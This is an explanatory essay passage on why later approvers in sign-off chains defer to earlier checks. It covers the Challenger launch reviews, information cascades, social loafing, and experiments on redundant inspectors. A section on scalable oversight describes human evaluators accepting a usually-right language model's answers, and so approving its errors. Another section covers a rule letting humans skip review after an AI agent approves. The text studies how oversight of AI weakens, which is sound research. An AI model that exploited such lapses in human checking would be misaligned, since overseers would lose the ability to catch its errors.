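Trust transfer differs from obedience to authority, in which people do what someone tells them because of that person's position. An obedient approver may think a change is dangerous and sign anyway because a director ordered it. An approver who has transferred trust believes the change is safe because a colleague approved it, and that colleague may be junior. One way to tell the two apart is to explain to the later approver what the earlier one checked. If a release manager learns that the team lead never looked at security and immediately asks for a security review, the problem was trust transfer. If the release manager already knew and signed because the director was waiting, it was obedience.

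Over-reliance on machines is harder to separate from trust transfer. O'Reilly's *The Nurse*, the preview of a third chapter of Wachter's book, describes automation bias as trusting the information on our monitors so much that we discount other sources, including our own eyes and ears. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) discusses a nurse who believed the display on a medicine cabinet over a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, and gave a very high dose of insulin before checking further. Her mistake was giving the display too much weight relative to other evidence about the dose.

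Trust transfer can happen without a machine, or with one that is perfectly accurate. The UCSF barcode system correctly confirmed that the pills matched the order, but the nurse took this to mean that the dose was safe. She may also have over-relied on the system, since she set aside her own doubts about the number of pills. The two problems need different remedies. A more reliable scanner would reduce the harm from over-reliance, but it wouldn't help a nurse who thinks the scanner checks whether the dose is safe.

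### Flight readiness before Challenger

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. The flight had passed through four levels of sign-off. At Level IV, contractors certified their own equipment, including Morton Thiokol for the boosters. At Level III, project managers at NASA's field centres reviewed the contractors' work, and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters. Level II was the shuttle programme office in Houston. Level I was NASA headquarters, which held its final readiness review on 15 January.

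The presidential commission led by William Rogers reported in June 1986 that important information had not reached the top of this chain. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. In July 1985, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until managers had resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Marshall's booster manager then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The commission found that the senior officials at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger.

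The night before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for severe cold, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Managers at Marshall challenged them. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and sent a signed recommendation to launch. The Level III managers did not tell Level I or Level II about the original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

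Thiokol's reversal looks more like giving way to pressure than trust transfer, since its engineers still thought the launch was dangerous. Trust transfer better describes what happened higher up, where officials at Levels I and II had a contractor's certification and Marshall's approval, and could take these to mean that nobody competent seriously objected. At least two of the four conditions failed. The 15 January review had considered a shuttle that would fly in ordinary Florida weather, so the forecast had in effect changed the version. The senior officials also had no way to tell that Marshall was accepting seal damage under repeated waivers, a lower standard than the approval suggested.

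Accounts of the accident disagree about how much the missing information mattered. The Rogers Commission criticised what it saw as a tendency at Marshall to keep serious problems to itself. A House of Representatives committee, reporting later in 1986, thought the fundamental problem was years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, not poor communication. The commission's findings partly support this view. Headquarters had received a briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985, which the commission considered detailed enough to require action before the next flight.

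The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that Marshall's managers had followed NASA's procedures as they understood them, rather than knowingly breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers became readier to accept that amount of damage, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Information also disappeared through what she called structural secrecy. Specialists knew things that other groups did not, and presentations became shorter as they moved up the hierarchy, so senior officials saw the conclusion that a risk was acceptable with much less of the engineering behind it. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had opposed the launch, was less forgiving in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), written with the historian James Hansen, and put more weight on the pressure that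 Marshall's managers applied.

If the commission was right, telling the senior officials about the waivers and the engineers' objections would probably have stopped the launch. Vaughan's explanation makes this less certain, at least for the waivers, because officials who shared Marshall's view of acceptable damage could have read the full history of the seals and still approved the flight.

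## When deferring to an earlier approval is reasonable

Deference means giving an earlier verdict weight in place of one's own inspection. Hospitals and software companies couldn't operate without it. The nurse with 39 pills and the officials above Marshall trusted checks that had missed what mattered, but their cases don't mean that approvers should disregard earlier verdicts.

Deference can be reasonable because reviewers have limited attention. An hour that the security reviewer spends on one change is an hour not spent on another. A good earlier check also leaves fewer faults to find, which makes the same search less useful. Once the approver's time would be more useful elsewhere, they should skip the search.

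### What a second search is worth

Suppose 10% of items have a fault, a missed fault costs the company $1,000, and a search takes $20 of an approver's time and finds 90% of faults. If no one has checked an item yet, searching it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × $1,000, or $90, well above the $20 cost.

Now suppose a first approver has already searched every item and caught 90% of the faults. Out of 1,000 items, 900 sound ones and 10 faulty ones get through, ignoring false rejections, so the fault rate is now about 1.1%. A second search of the same quality saves about $10 but still costs $20. The second approver is right to skip it, especially if other, unchecked items are waiting.

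If the first approver caught only 30% of the faults, 70 faulty items remain among 970, a rate of 7.2%. A second search then saves about $65, so skipping it is a mistake. The team lead in the earlier example caught 30% of the security holes, so a security reviewer who defers to the team lead makes this mistake.

With these costs, a search is worthwhile whenever the fault rate is above 20 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about 2.2%. The first approver has to catch about 80% of faults to bring the rate below that. Even if the first check catches 90%, a second search is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than about $2,000. Organisations tend to set up sign-off chains where mistakes are very expensive, which is where the argument for skipping the second search is weakest.

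These figures are for a second approver who finds 90% of the faults the first one missed. Under the high level of dependence described earlier, the second approver would find only 45% of them, and a search after a good first check would save about $5. Correlated misses are therefore another reason to skip a repeat of the same search, and a reason to make a different one that might find what the first approver tends to overlook.

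### Not knowing how good the first check was

Approvers can do this calculation only if they know how many faults the first check catches, and they often don't. Suppose half of all first checks are careful and catch 90% of faults, the other half are cursory and catch 30%, and both look the same on the screen. About 4.3% of approved items are then faulty. A second search saves about $38, so the second approver should search every item. Skipping the search is better only when fewer than about one in six first checks is cursory. Many approvals in the code-review records described earlier had no comments at all, so there is little reason to think cursory checks are that rare.

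It is often cheaper for the second approver to ask how carefully an item was checked than to do a search. If the first approver answers truthfully, the second can skip the items that were checked carefully. When half the checks are careful, this information is worth about $5 per item, a quarter of the cost of a search.

A company can also measure the quality of the first check by searching a sample of approved items again. A hundred second searches would find about one fault if the first approver is careful and six or seven if the first approver is cursory. The searches cost $2,000 and recover only about half of that if the first approver is careful, so the company pays about $1,000 to learn that its second approver can safely defer. A second approver who always defers never gets this information and wouldn't notice if the first approver became careless. Past records also mislead if the proposer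 can choose who checks first, because the average record may not describe the person chosen.

### Reliance between medicines regulators

Medicines regulators openly defer to one another. A company normally needs approval in each country where it wants to sell a new drug, and many national regulators lack the staff to repeat an assessment that a larger agency has already done. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on good reliance practices allows a regulator to give significant weight to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for its own decision. WHO distinguishes this from recognition, in which a regulator accepts the other authority's decision itself.

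The guidance addresses several risks of informal deference. The relying regulator should confirm that the product is essentially the same as the one the other authority assessed, so that it does not approve a different version. It should also be open about which authorities it relies on and how. WHO separately evaluates regulators and publishes a list of those that meet its standard, which gives a small agency some evidence about the quality of the first check. The agency can then spend its time on questions the first regulator did not have to answer, such as whether the drug will keep in a hotter climate.

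Reliance still lets one error affect many approvals. If the first authority misses a dangerous side effect, the regulators that relied on it will probably miss it too. But if they have declared their reliance, people can tell that ten approvals don't represent ten full assessments, and the regulators know which decisions to reopen if the first authority withdraws its approval.

### How a cascade forms

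The calculation above covers one approver deferring to one check. When many people decide in sequence, the group can do badly even if each person has good reasons to defer. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, worked out how such an information cascade arises.

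In a simple model, people take turns saying whether a code change is sound or faulty, when both are equally likely. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and each wants only to give the right answer.

The first person has only their own evidence, so they follow it. The second can work out what that evidence was. If the second person's own evidence agrees with it, they give the same answer. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume the second person breaks the tie by following their own.

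Suppose the first two people both say "sound". The third person then knows of two pieces of evidence that the change is sound. Even if their own evidence suggests a fault, it cancels only one of those pieces, and the chance that the change is sound is still 70%. The third person therefore says "sound" whatever their own evidence suggests. The fourth person realises this and learns nothing from the third answer, so they are in the same position as the third and also say "sound", as does everyone after them.

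If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The line locks in as soon as such a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the share of runs that lock onto the wrong answer is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%.

Each person does better by following the others than by relying on their own evidence, which is wrong 30% of the time. But the group then uses almost none of its members' evidence. A majority vote among five people who couldn't see each other's answers would be wrong about 16% of the time, almost the same as a cascade of a thousand people. A majority vote among a hundred independent people would hardly ever be wrong.

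The share of wrong cascades depends partly on how people break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that undecided people toss a coin, which raises the share to about 24.7% because the second person's agreement may reflect only the coin toss. Banerjee assumes that they follow their own evidence, partly to show that herding happens even under assumptions that discourage it.

Banerjee also gives an example with 100 diners choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants. Before anyone has private evidence, restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine diners have evidence in favour of B, but the one who favours A happens to choose first. The second diner's evidence cancels the first diner's, so she relies on A's slight initial advantage and goes there too. Everyone else also chooses A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

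The second diner made the best choice she could for herself, but the people behind her learned nothing from it. Banerjee calls this a herd externality, meaning that her decision harms others. He points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the line might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Nobody in either model is lazy or afraid to disagree, so hiring more conscientious approvers would not remove the problem.

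A cascade contains so little evidence that a little more can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that public evidence can do this even if it is weaker than one person's private evidence and a great many people have already joined. In their calculation for a line of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time, an average of ten public releases along the way raises the chance of ending up in the correct cascade from 81%, with no public evidence, to 98%. For the login page, publishing the result of one new security test could do more good than adding another signature.

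The order of approvers also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that if the most accurate person decides first, everyone else follows and the group uses only that person's evidence. They suggest that it may be better for the least accurate person to go first, since someone with better evidence can still break a mistaken cascade later. A company that has its most respected engineer sign first may be giving up most of what the later approvers know.

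### Chains that stop at the first refusal

In the cascade model, the line continues whatever people say, whereas one refusal ends a sign-off chain.

With the same evidence and tie-breaking rule, a faulty change gets past the first two approvers only if both have misleading evidence, which happens 9% of the time. The third approver then sees two approvals and approves regardless of their own evidence, as does everyone after that. A chain of ten therefore lets through the same 9% of faulty changes as a chain of two. If the third approver had relied on their own evidence, the figure would have been 2.7%.

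Only approvals can cascade in multi-stage sign-off. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an author submits a paper to one journal after another and each referee learns of the earlier rejections. Only rejections can build up in that case, because the process ends once a journal accepts the paper.

A chain that stops at the first refusal also rejects many sound changes. In the original model, 15.5% of sound changes get the wrong verdict, since disagreement between the first two people lets the third start afresh. In the chain, either of the first two approvers can end the process because of misleading evidence, and 51% of sound changes fail.

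Evidence in real reviews is also less symmetrical than the model assumes. If the security reviewer finds a working attack on the login page, that is close to conclusive, and two earlier approvals are unlikely to outweigh it. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the page is secure. The reviewer is more likely to skip looking for an attack because of the earlier approvals than to dismiss one they have found.

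If people in the model have to pay for their evidence, the second person's isn't worth even a small fee, because it can at most produce a tie. Later people's evidence isn't worth buying either, so everyone copies the first person and the whole line is wrong 30% of the time, twice as often as when evidence was free. A search for security holes is worth more than the evidence in the model because it can turn up something decisive, but it also takes a good deal of work.

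### What people do in experiments

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory by paying people to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the urn and then announced a guess to the others. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses gave later participants good reason to ignore their own ball, and some of those cascades settled on the wrong urn.

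Larger datasets suggest that people follow others less than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and used the results to estimate when following others would have paid better than following one's own evidence. In those situations, participants still followed their own evidence more than half the time. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were more than two to one, although anything above even odds should have been enough. In a working paper version, Weizsäcker put participants' earnings in these situations at 53% of what was possible.

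In a reply to Weizsäcker with the same title, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that this conclusion was too harsh. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the private evidence from the results, although the experimenters had fixed it in advance and told the participants what it was. Chance variation in the results could therefore make a sensible choice look like a mistake. In four treatments, the estimates implied that the first person in line, who had nobody to follow, should bet against their own evidence.

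Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true reliabilities to analyse about 30,700 decisions, most of them from the same experiments. When following others was better, participants chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own evidence was the better guide, they chose correctly 92% of the time. They tended to switch to following others once the chance that their own evidence was wrong reached 61%. The bias towards one's own evidence is therefore real but smaller than Weizsäcker reported, and participants still earned 87% of what they could have when following others was better.

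Ye summarises a later experiment by Angrisani and colleagues (2021), in which people could give graded answers instead of choosing between two. Participants gave about the right weight to their own evidence but too little to their predecessors' answers. One explanation is that they doubted others' ability to interpret evidence.

Theory also points to an error in the other direction. Dasaratha and He (2020), as described by Ye, show that people who overlook the connections between earlier decisions can give the earliest ones too much weight. If the second and third people simply copied the first, a fourth who treats all three answers as independent counts the first person's evidence three times.

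This kind of double counting could lead an approver to skip a worthwhile search. With the earlier costs, if the first approver catches 65% of faults, a second search would save about $34. The second approver's search would cost $40, so skipping it is right. The third approver can search for $20 but sees two approvals and assumes that both colleagues searched equally well. On that assumption, another search would save only $12, so the third approver skips it too, even though it would still save about $34.

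The same person can trust earlier answers too little in one case and too much in another. In a cascade, only the first two answers carry any evidence, however many follow. Someone who gives every answer half the weight an independent answer deserves will therefore trust two matching answers too little and six too much.

Most of these experiments gave people their evidence for free. *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004) charged a small fee for it. In theory only the first person should have paid, but participants bought much more evidence than that. This is mildly encouraging for sign-off chains, although paying a small fee in a short game is much easier than reading 400 lines of code.

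People who rely too much on their own evidence make worse decisions themselves but can help everyone who decides after them, because their decisions are more informative. Frey and van de Rijt found the opposite effect in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020). They asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes was larger, and showed some participants how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. Seeing these counts made individual answers more accurate, but the majority was wrong more often.

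The *Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"* reports that, on questions most people get right on their own, majorities were correct in 179 of 200 cases when participants answered independently and in 160 of 200 when they could see earlier answers. Independent mistakes tend to be scattered, so the majority outvotes them. People who can see earlier answers may make fewer mistakes overall, but those mistakes are concentrated in groups where the first few people were wrong.

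EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* reports that, in an online version with groups of up to 100, groups eventually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones they did not recover even after 100 people had answered. The appendix also has some evidence that seeing earlier answers helps on questions that most people get wrong alone. In the 100-person groups, majorities answered 30% of these correctly when earlier answers were visible and 9% when they were not, although groups of 15 showed no such gain. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few correct early answers may have made later participants think about the question differently. The percentages don't carry over directly to an approval chain, because these groups decided by majority and a chain requires everyone to approve. The clustering of mistakes does carry over, since a fault gets through a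 chain only if every approver misses it.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

A person who checks an AI system's answers faces a similar choice about when to defer. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways people can evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. An experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) seemed promising because people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people working without it.

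Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a less promising explanation, that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On a test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the participant compared with 5.6 for incorrect ones. Accuracy was highest when the participant sent no messages. If cross-examining the model had been the main source of the improvement, one might expect longer conversations to be more accurate.

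This pattern didn't appear in a second test, about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. Recchia and colleagues think this fits their explanation, because few participants could have known those answers already. But the evidence is indirect. Participants may have talked longer about the factual questions they found hardest, and got more of them wrong because those questions were harder.

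A person who answers the questions they know and defers to a model on the rest can outscore both the model and themselves working alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. The person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, for a score of about 70. The model gets 75% of every kind of question right. If the person answers the 40 they know and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, the team scores 40 + 45 = 85.

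A better model might get all 40 of those questions right and 57 of the other 60. It would score 97 alone, and so would the team, because the person defers on all three questions the model gets wrong and approves its answers. As the model improves, there are fewer questions on which the person can correct it, and eventually there are none.

Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 106 UK freelancers. They answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial view, saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers had told them that the model's answers were usually, but not always, correct. Half also received suggestions from the model about what to look up.

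The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants could have done as well by accepting every answer without doing any research.

Participants in both groups also became more confident in the model's wrong answers after the research. Many treated finding no evidence against an answer as support for it. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right. But the questions were outside their expertise, and experts judged that, on the questions the model got wrong, only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that expert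 judges or stronger methods of oversight might do better.

Anyone who wanted only to get as many correct answers as possible in that experiment had good reason to defer, but deferring would have been useless for finding out when the model was wrong. This conflict grows as models improve. If a model's error rate falls from 25% to 1%, a search that finds the same share of errors prevents a twenty-fifth as much harm per answer, assuming that each error does the same harm. Deferring then looks increasingly sensible on any single answer, but an evaluator who defers approves nearly all of the remaining errors.

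## Why later checkers search less

Some approvers deliberately skip another search because they have concluded that it would take more effort than it is worth. Others do search, but more briefly or less attentively than they would if nobody had checked before them, and they may not notice that they are doing so.

### Effort and responsibility

Social loafing is working less hard because others share the responsibility. Psychologists detect it by comparing people who work in a group with people who do the same task alone. In experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others were doing the same. Karau and Williams proposed in 1993 that people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect their effort to help bring about a result they value. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a teaching resource, adds that people who think their contribution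 is redundant may disengage even when the group has no trouble coordinating.

Cymek (2024) reviews earlier research in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* and reports that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner performs well and when everyone's contributions duplicate one another. Approvers who repeat a competent colleague's check meet the last two conditions. They may well meet the first too, since a signature shows who approved a change but not how hard they looked.

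Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less personal duty to act when others could also act. It is best known from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency if others are present. It can cause loafing, but people also loaf for other reasons. A security reviewer may feel fully responsible for the login page and still spend ten minutes on it instead of an hour, because an excellent team lead has already read the code. Another reviewer may feel that the page is somebody else's problem but read every line because a manager will look at the comments.

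### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

Adding a safeguard can also add a source of common-mode error, a single fault that makes every component fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if another stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Each new guard might likewise be helping the attackers. A corrupt approver usually does less damage than a corrupt guard, because the other approvers can still refuse.

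Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which guards become less reliable because they expect others to do the job. His third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) compares this to motorists driving faster once they have seat belts. In the software company, programmers might submit rougher code because they know three people will read it.

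To show how shirking could cancel the benefit of extra guards, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The table shows the whole force's effectiveness under each assumption, if one effective guard is enough.

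| Guards | Subtracting 15 points per extra guard | Multiplying by 0.85 per extra guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Two guards are best with subtraction, and five are worse than one, whereas with multiplication five are best and a sixth does very little harm. If the multiplier is 0.95, a force of five is about 99% effective. Bunn pointed out that there were no public data on how strong the effect is, so Sagan had given a warning but had not shown that sites should stop adding guards. Extra guards might even make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought that guards in a larger force would be more likely to stay and fight.

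Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation. Shirking alone wasted effort but did not make the site less secure in the long run. This result depends on his assumption that each guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, so a manager can eventually make up for the shirking by hiring more guards. The models can only show what a given amount of shirking would do, so experiments are needed to measure how much people actually shirk.

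### Checking one after the other

*Sequential Human Redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) reports the experiments closest to a sign-off chain. Participants worked on three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant. One task was to check product quality, either alone or as the first or second of two people who checked the same products in turn.

In one experiment, the second checker could not see the first checker's evaluations, and neither checker put in less effort than people who worked alone. In the other, the second checker received the first checker's evaluations, which were almost always right. Second checkers then verified the products less and less often over time, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone did. First checkers worked as hard as people who worked alone.

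The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the task that only they were responsible for. Checking less after a nearly perfect colleague can be sensible if the time has a better use, but these participants seem to have worked less overall.

In both experiments, the pairs still verified more products between them and found more defects than a single checker did. A second checker who looks at only some of the items can catch a few faults the first one missed, as long as the first one has not slackened too.

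Cymek wondered whether people loafed because they were doing three tasks at once, so in 2024 she repeated both arrangements with a single task. Participants searched blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. They moved a small window over each image to sharpen part of it, so Cymek could record how much of the image they examined and for how long.

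When second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks, the 60 participants again showed no sign of loafing. People who worked alone found 3.6 of the nine targets in each block of images, and pairs found 6.4. This was slightly more than the roughly 5.7 expected from two people who each had the lone inspectors' success rate and whose misses were independent. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging three compared with 1.6 for people who worked alone.

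When second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors had. However, they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs again did better than people working alone. Spending less time searching therefore doesn't always make an inspection worse. A mark shows the inspector where to look, which may account for some of the time saved. In a sign-off chain, the faults that matter are the ones the earlier approver missed, so the later approver gets no such help in finding them.

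In the experiment without visible marks, participants only believed that they had partners. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results into pairs. This keeps the comparison controlled but leaves out anything that colleagues learn about each other over months of work.

How good the first checker seems to be also matters. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which the second person spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. In another study, people inspected images of a copper part for cracks and could see a colleague's earlier results, which included only 66% of the cracks. Those who believed the colleague was very experienced found as many cracks as those who had heard nothing about the colleague's experience, so the results seem to have counted for more than the colleague's reputation.

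The workplace evidence is harder to interpret. In interview studies that Cymek cites, hospital staff said that double-checking drug doses weakens individual responsibility and effort, and that people neglect the checks under time pressure or defer to authority. Studies of breast cancer screening have had mixed results on whether a second reader finds more cancers. They did not record how hard each reader looked, so they can't show whether loafing explains the disappointing results.

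### Watching at the same time

People who share a monitoring task can each do worse than people who work alone. In the two experiments of Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other work. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. The partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected individual feedback afterwards, each did about as well as someone working alone, and pairs did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had already found in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) that expecting such feedback reduced loafing.

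A smaller experiment, with 36 participants, shows more clearly how the advantage disappears. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) simulated a chemical plant's control room, where an automated system reported on its reaction chambers 144 times in 48 minutes. Participants had to open two readings to verify a report fully. Those working alone fully verified about 112 reports on average, while those with a partner each verified about 85. Together, two partners covered 125 reports. They would have covered about 137 if each had verified as many as the people working alone and had chosen which ones independently.

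The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but the sample was small, so the second person may still have added something. It is more worrying that as the session went on, people working alone verified slightly more reports while people with partners verified slightly fewer. Pairs were clearly ahead only in the first few minutes.

Pairs probably did better in sequence than side by side because both partners can slacken when they work in parallel. Suppose someone working alone finds eight of every nine failures, and someone who slackens finds a quarter fewer, or six. If both partners slacken, each misses a third of the failures. If their misses are independent, together they miss a third of a third, or one in nine, the same as one person working alone. If only the second partner slackens, the pair misses a third of one ninth, or one in 27.

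It is less clear why the first person in a sequence keeps working. First checkers worked just as hard when nobody would see their results as when the second checker could, so feeling judged by a colleague may not be the reason. Cymek suggests that people loaf less on difficult tasks because they feel their contribution is needed, and finding a faint letter in a noisy image is difficult. Comparing two readings with an automated report is easy, and in the 2016 experiment the system never made a mistake, so participants had no sign that their cross-checks were useful. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

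Most sign-off chains resemble the sequence with visible evaluations. Based on this evidence, the team lead will probably work normally, and the security reviewer will probably look less hard if the team lead seems reliable. Together, they should still catch more than either would alone.

### When a machine checks first

In Cymek and colleagues (2023), *Lean back or lean in?*, the earlier checker was a robot arm called Panda. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which Panda had already marked the defects. (Panda only pretended to inspect the boards, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves.)

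The 320 images were divided into four blocks of 80, with 24 defects per block. The robot, Panda, marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2.

Both groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about the same share of it, roughly 90%. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that people who followed the robot moved the window over the board as before but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, a company could not detect this kind of loafing by timing its reviewers or recording which files they open.

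The evidence is thin, since each person had only five chances to miss a defect. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts differences in the expected direction alone. Lack of practice could also explain the difference, because people working alone had spent three blocks finding defects themselves, while those working with the robot had never needed to find one.

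People can feel more responsible for a team's failure when their partner is a machine than when it is a person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants whose team had committed a moral failure rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average when the other member was an AI system and 40.8 when it was a person. This counts against the idea that people simply hand their responsibility to the machine. But people who accept blame after a failure may not have searched carefully beforehand. The students who missed Panda's errors also felt responsible.

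Machine output can also make reviewers work longer. The 2025 paper *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* reports randomised trials of MetaMateCR, which writes patches in response to reviewers' comments. In the first trial, reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt they had to check these as well as the programmer's code. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen. An approval from an AI reviewer could instead shorten reviews, because reviewers may take it to mean that a check is already complete, whereas the patches gave them something new to check.

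AI reviews are already common in software. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Of those who described how they respond to AI comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid. Checking comments catches the AI reviewer's false alarms but not the faults it missed. To find those, reviewers have to search the rest of the code, but in the ChatGPT experiment described earlier, they mostly concentrated on the parts the automated review had pointed out. Records may also hide a drop in human effort. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that machine comments can inflate the apparent effort behind a review if nobody separates them from human ones.

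Some rules explicitly allow the human checker to search less. karectl's *Two-Person Review Rule* (2025) covers researchers' requests to take material out of a secure research environment. An AI agent always reviews the request first, and a person must review it second. If the agent asks for changes or refers the request upwards, the person must review it in full. If the agent approves, the person may accept its findings without examining each item again.

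The rule therefore lets people skip the search when the agent could have missed something, so a fault that the agent overlooks may get no human review, even though one it notices gets a full review. If the person accepts the agent's findings whenever they can, the record shows two reviews but only one inspection took place, and the second stage will almost certainly miss what the first one missed. The rule does require the record to show that the person relied on the agent, which stops later readers from counting two independent checks. It also saves time on low-risk requests, which may be a reasonable tradeoff if the agent rarely misses anything serious.

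### Faults become rarer along the chain

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is a concern in breast cancer screening, where only three to five women in 1,000 have cancer, and in airport security, where screeners may see thousands of harmless bags for each weapon. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images partly so that screeners find something more often.

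People who work alone also search less when faults are rare, so this effect is not a form of social loafing. Someone who has opened 200 changes in a row that had no faults may stop searching a little sooner on the next one. In Cymek's 2024 experiment, only a tenth of the images contained a target. People working alone uncovered 89% of the image area but found only 40% of the targets. Each target was found by several participants, so none was impossible to see. The rarity of targets probably contributed to the misses, but participants also saw a coloured frame that signalled them to hurry, and the experiment had no comparison group that searched for common targets.

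Each stage of a sign-off chain makes faults rarer for the next. In the earlier example, they fall from one change in ten for the team lead to one in about 813 for the release manager. Suppose this rarity raises the miss rate from 10% for the team lead to 20% for the reviewer and 40% for the release manager. Of 100 faulty changes, ten would get past the team lead, two past the reviewer and 0.8 past the release manager, compared with 0.1 if everyone missed 10%. These rates are invented, but they show how a chain could lose most of the benefit of its later stages even if nobody loafed or knew what the others had decided.

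Rarity might also explain the result with the robot. By the end of the third block, people working alone had met 72 defects that they had to find for themselves, while people working after Panda had met none. The five defects that Panda missed were therefore much rarer for the people working after it. To separate rarity from loafing, researchers could give people working alone a set of boards with only five defects. If they also found about 3.3, the robot partner would not be needed to explain the result.

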